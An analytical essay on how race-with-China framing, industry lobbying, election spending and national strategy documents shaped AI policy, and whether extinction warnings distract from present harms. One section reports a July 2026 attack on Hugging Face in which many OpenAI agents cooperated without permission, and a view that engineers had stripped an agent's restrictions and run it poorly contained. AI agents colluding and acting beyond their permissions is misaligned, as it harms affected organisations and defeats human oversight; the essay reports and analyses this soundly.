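Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI, and three colleagues have studied how American technology companies used the race with China as an argument. One of the four, a journalist, described much of their research in Transformer. The group traces the American fear of losing that race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned at a Senate hearing on the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

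Companies that sell to the military made the argument more bluntly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, though his manifesto barely mentions China.

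The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These figures show who gained from the race framing, but not that the framing produced the contracts. The Pentagon had its own reasons, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already asking technology companies for help against China in 2019. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks conclude that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the narrative by treating AI as a matter of national security. They attribute to others the criticism that it serves technology firms and defence contractors.

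Companies and the state are hard to separate here because some people belonged to both. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and federal money for chip factories. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* says the last recommendation "materialized" in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which included $52 billion in subsidies. But Congress had created the subsidy programme in a defence law two months before the report, when a worldwide chip shortage was closing car plants. The commission had published earlier recommendations, so it may have contributed, but it can hardly have been the only cause.

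The race framing is also too flexible to explain a particular policy. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a conference where Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but thought it was good to spread AI built on American technology around the world. Each favoured the policy that suited their own company. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the framing helps proposals pass, but lobbying and office politics determine which proposals are framed that way.

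### Winning a clause and losing a vote

The ten-year ban on state AI laws shows both the influence of lobbying and its limits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* credits the industry with persuading the administration and Republican leaders to put the ban in the 2025 budget bill. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements supporting the ban. In an advertisement from the group, a manufacturer said, "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Obsolete's reporter noted the irony that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does.

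The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a campaigner who could not remember the technology industry suffering such a defeat. It also describes a split in Trump's coalition between libertarian technologists and populists such as Steve Bannon.

The defeat of the moratorium shows how hard it is to assign credit for a policy outcome. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups much of the credit, because the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn might not have turned against the moratorium without their coalition. But Blackburn had been ready to compromise while she believed that child safety and artists' likenesses would be exempt, and many of the other opponents also cared mainly about present harms. The article calls the result a victory for groups opposed to the technology industry rather than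 for AI safety. This reading seems right, because a senator's vote against the industry is weak evidence that she fears extinction.

### Money in the 2026 elections

After that defeat, the industry put money into elections. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour safeguards, and hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026. AI companies were funding both sides, but the opponents of regulation had much more money.

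Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (November 2025) thought the attack had helped Bores, because he had been far from the lead and suddenly had a $100 million enemy.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that an affiliated group, Think Big, then spent $118,350 against him. Soon after its advertisements began, Transformer learned that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act, and in December she got one. Despite the timing, the advertisements may not have caused this, since they attacked a congressional candidate, not the governor. Companies had also been able to lobby her directly since June, when the legislature passed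 the bill, and since September she had been able to copy California's milder SB 53. The committee's money may have worked as a threat to other politicians, and the committee would want them to think so. Vote counts wouldn't show this effect, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduces.

Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) describes how an international team reviewed research literature and media reports and identified 27 patterns in how the industry captures the public account of AI and its regulation. The catalogue is useful for recognizing these methods, but it can't be used to determine how often each one succeeds, and press reports probably over-represent the successes.

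### One incident and several responses

Events might influence governments more than advisers or money do. The main event was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which large numbers of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission. In September, after his own company had disclosed attacks by its models, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It asked companies to admit outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its speed, and governments to cooperate worldwide. The title of a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", expressed the same demand.

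Every government saw the same news within weeks, which makes the summer a rough natural experiment in whether events alone drive policy. The responses differed, and each government mostly did more of what it was already equipped or inclined to do. The EU sent formal questions under powers it had held since August. The UK put more money into testing and sought an international compact. The US asked six companies to sign a one-page list of promises, and India made no visible change.

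The experiment is poor in several respects. The countries differ in more than their narratives, since the companies are American and the attacks raised a question of jurisdiction everywhere else. Governments also watched one another, so their responses are not independent. Other events could also have affected those responses, including a cyber attack on a British ministry and an American election that changed control of Congress. The comparison can show that a shock doesn't dictate policy, but not how much of the difference came from narratives rather than from laws, budgets and where the companies are.

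People disagreed about what had happened. Those who already feared a loss of control saw the attack as an example of it. Newport, a sceptic about superintelligence, saw reckless engineers who took a common kind of software agent, removed its restrictions, and ran it in a poorly contained environment. He blames their belief that humanity's fate depends on winning the race, which he thinks makes people careless about damage along the way. He sees the attack as a case of negligence that calls for ordinary discipline. The facts of the attack fit both accounts.

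Boine describes a similar, earlier case. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China published its national AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's wins China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans in 1957, and suggested the matches influenced the plan's timing and ambition. The American commission under Schmidt later complained that the defeat had shocked other countries into action but not the United States.

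China published its AI plan two months after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, but the timing alone doesn't show that the defeat led to the plan. Canada had published a strategy that March, and many governments were writing one. Boine notes that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, although Americans read it as a challenge and responded with containment, which gave China a reason to become self-reliant. Her argument that the race became partly real because people believed in it is plausible for China's response to containment. The Dutch benefits scandal is a stronger case of an event changing policy, because official findings about the harm came before the reforms.

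### What national strategies have in common

Strategy documents show which parts of a narrative officials were willing to print. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) closely read and compared official texts from China, the United States, France and Germany. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) summarises their finding that all four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and invoked a grand national legacy and international competition. Bareis and Katzenbach also found that the futures the four countries then proposed differed a great deal, in line with their politics and economies, so the shared opening argument did not commit them to a common policy.

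Bucher and colleagues examined 22 strategies from 21 European countries, 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They mapped the structure of each document, then looked for passages that appealed to emotion. They sorted these passages into six smaller narratives and then into three large ones. They also interviewed three policy experts, one of whom sat on three committees that were drafting strategies. As a check, they ran software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral.

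In the first of the three narratives, governments attach values such as fairness and human dignity to AI. In the second, they make AI feel familiar and national. The German government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality, and the Czech government recalled that a Czech writer had introduced the word "robot". In the third, governments combine fear with hope and then call on people to act. The Belgian document promised that AI could set people free and almost immediately warned that Belgium might fall behind. Sentiment-analysis software scored most sentences as neutral or positive, but it found negative sentences throughout nearly every document, with the largest shares in Austria's and Iceland's. The software is a weak check because it was built for social media posts.

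The fears in these documents include unemployment, biased recruitment, loss of privacy and, above all, losing the AI race. The documents' values come from the critical narrative, and their urgency comes from the race and development framings. All the documents predate ChatGPT, so the method of combining fear with reassurance existed before the warnings of 2023 gave officials a much larger fear to use.

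The interviews come closest to explaining how the language entered the strategies. One adviser said the president of one country had imposed the rhetoric, and another described the aim as "a political mandate for action". Bucher and colleagues also suspect that governments copied each other because a standard text attracts less blame than an original one. If so, the language could have spread without lobbyists or philosophers promoting it. They don't claim to show that the strategies changed anyone's behaviour, and three interviews are too few to establish how common any of these motives were.

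Narratives also change as they move from scientists to ministries. In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, scientific and technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to all of humanity. Government bodies usually presented it as a national matter, and whether they wrote about enemies or about risks to manage appeared to depend on the kind of agency. An official in a defence ministry who accepts the extinction warning will probably describe it as a threat to the country. This could explain why "safety" turned into "security" in London and Washington within a few months of each other, even without lobbying, though the two governments may also have influenced one another.

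### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit and of Biden's order complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Nature* had already argued this in a 2023 editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a similar view from Britain's House of Lords, which called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editorial that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to consider both extinction and present harms, but it doesn't settle whether attention to one reduces attention to the other.

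*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim in its title on 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

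The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines, compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
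| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the catastrophic headlines distracted people from immediate harm, they should have lowered concern about it. The only drop was 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and was not reproduced in the larger third study. In the first study, the headlines made people somewhat more worried about immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group thought AI more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and more likely to cause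 it.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, that frightened readers forget about biased software. Hoes was similarly cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Participants saw a few headlines once and answered immediately, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage.

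The more important limit is that survey participants don't have to choose between concerns. They can give ten points each to extinction and discrimination, but ministers and civil servants have limited time, and a civil servant who is drafting a rule on frontier models is not drafting one on tenant screening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

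The existential-risk narrative does not seem to have reached governments through public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. A survey of voters is the wrong way to measure the drawbacks of a message that persuades ministers but not voters, because the attention that matters is that of the few hundred people who write policy.

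Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that governments set up taskforces on hypothetical systems while protections for workers and limits on surveillance depend on inadequate laws. The objection has some merit, but the governments that later weakened or delayed protections against bias mostly gave reasons other than extinction. Growth has competed more visibly than extinction for officials' attention. A proper test of the objection would track staff hours and budgets in the same agencies from before 2023 to the present.

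### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics also suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe because it is profitable. An opinion piece in Raconteur called fearmongering "a well-oiled feature of the AI business model" that keeps money coming in while high costs and concentrated power go unchallenged. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors. Rules based on these fears could also benefit large companies, which can afford to comply. The AI Now Institute sees the American safety institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the government accepted regulation led by the industry's own experts.

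Boine answers that the suspicion ignores the companies' history. OpenAI's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence, and most early employees joined because they believed in it, before there was a product to advertise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings attracted the investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, which then made people worry more about extinction, so the hype may have caused the warnings. Even if warnings did attract money, they would not necessarily have drawn attention away from present harms, which companies worry about because such harms damage their brands.

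A belief can be both sincere and profitable. Amodei's support for chip controls follows from what he says about powerful AI, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The camp that warns about advanced AI shares money and staff with the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the funder's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to general AI, and he started an investment fund soon afterwards. According to Transformer, the fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

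A company's conduct is more informative when a rule based on its own warnings would go against its interests. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction in 2023, yet a year later the company and much of the industry opposed SB 1047. That opposition counts equally against reading the warnings as a plan to obtain regulation and as a promise to accept it. Anthropic bore a real cost when it gave $20 million to support candidates who favour safeguards. Its call for the industry to coordinate the pace of development is harder to judge, because an agreed slowdown would reduce the danger if Amodei is right, but would also protect the companies now in the lead.
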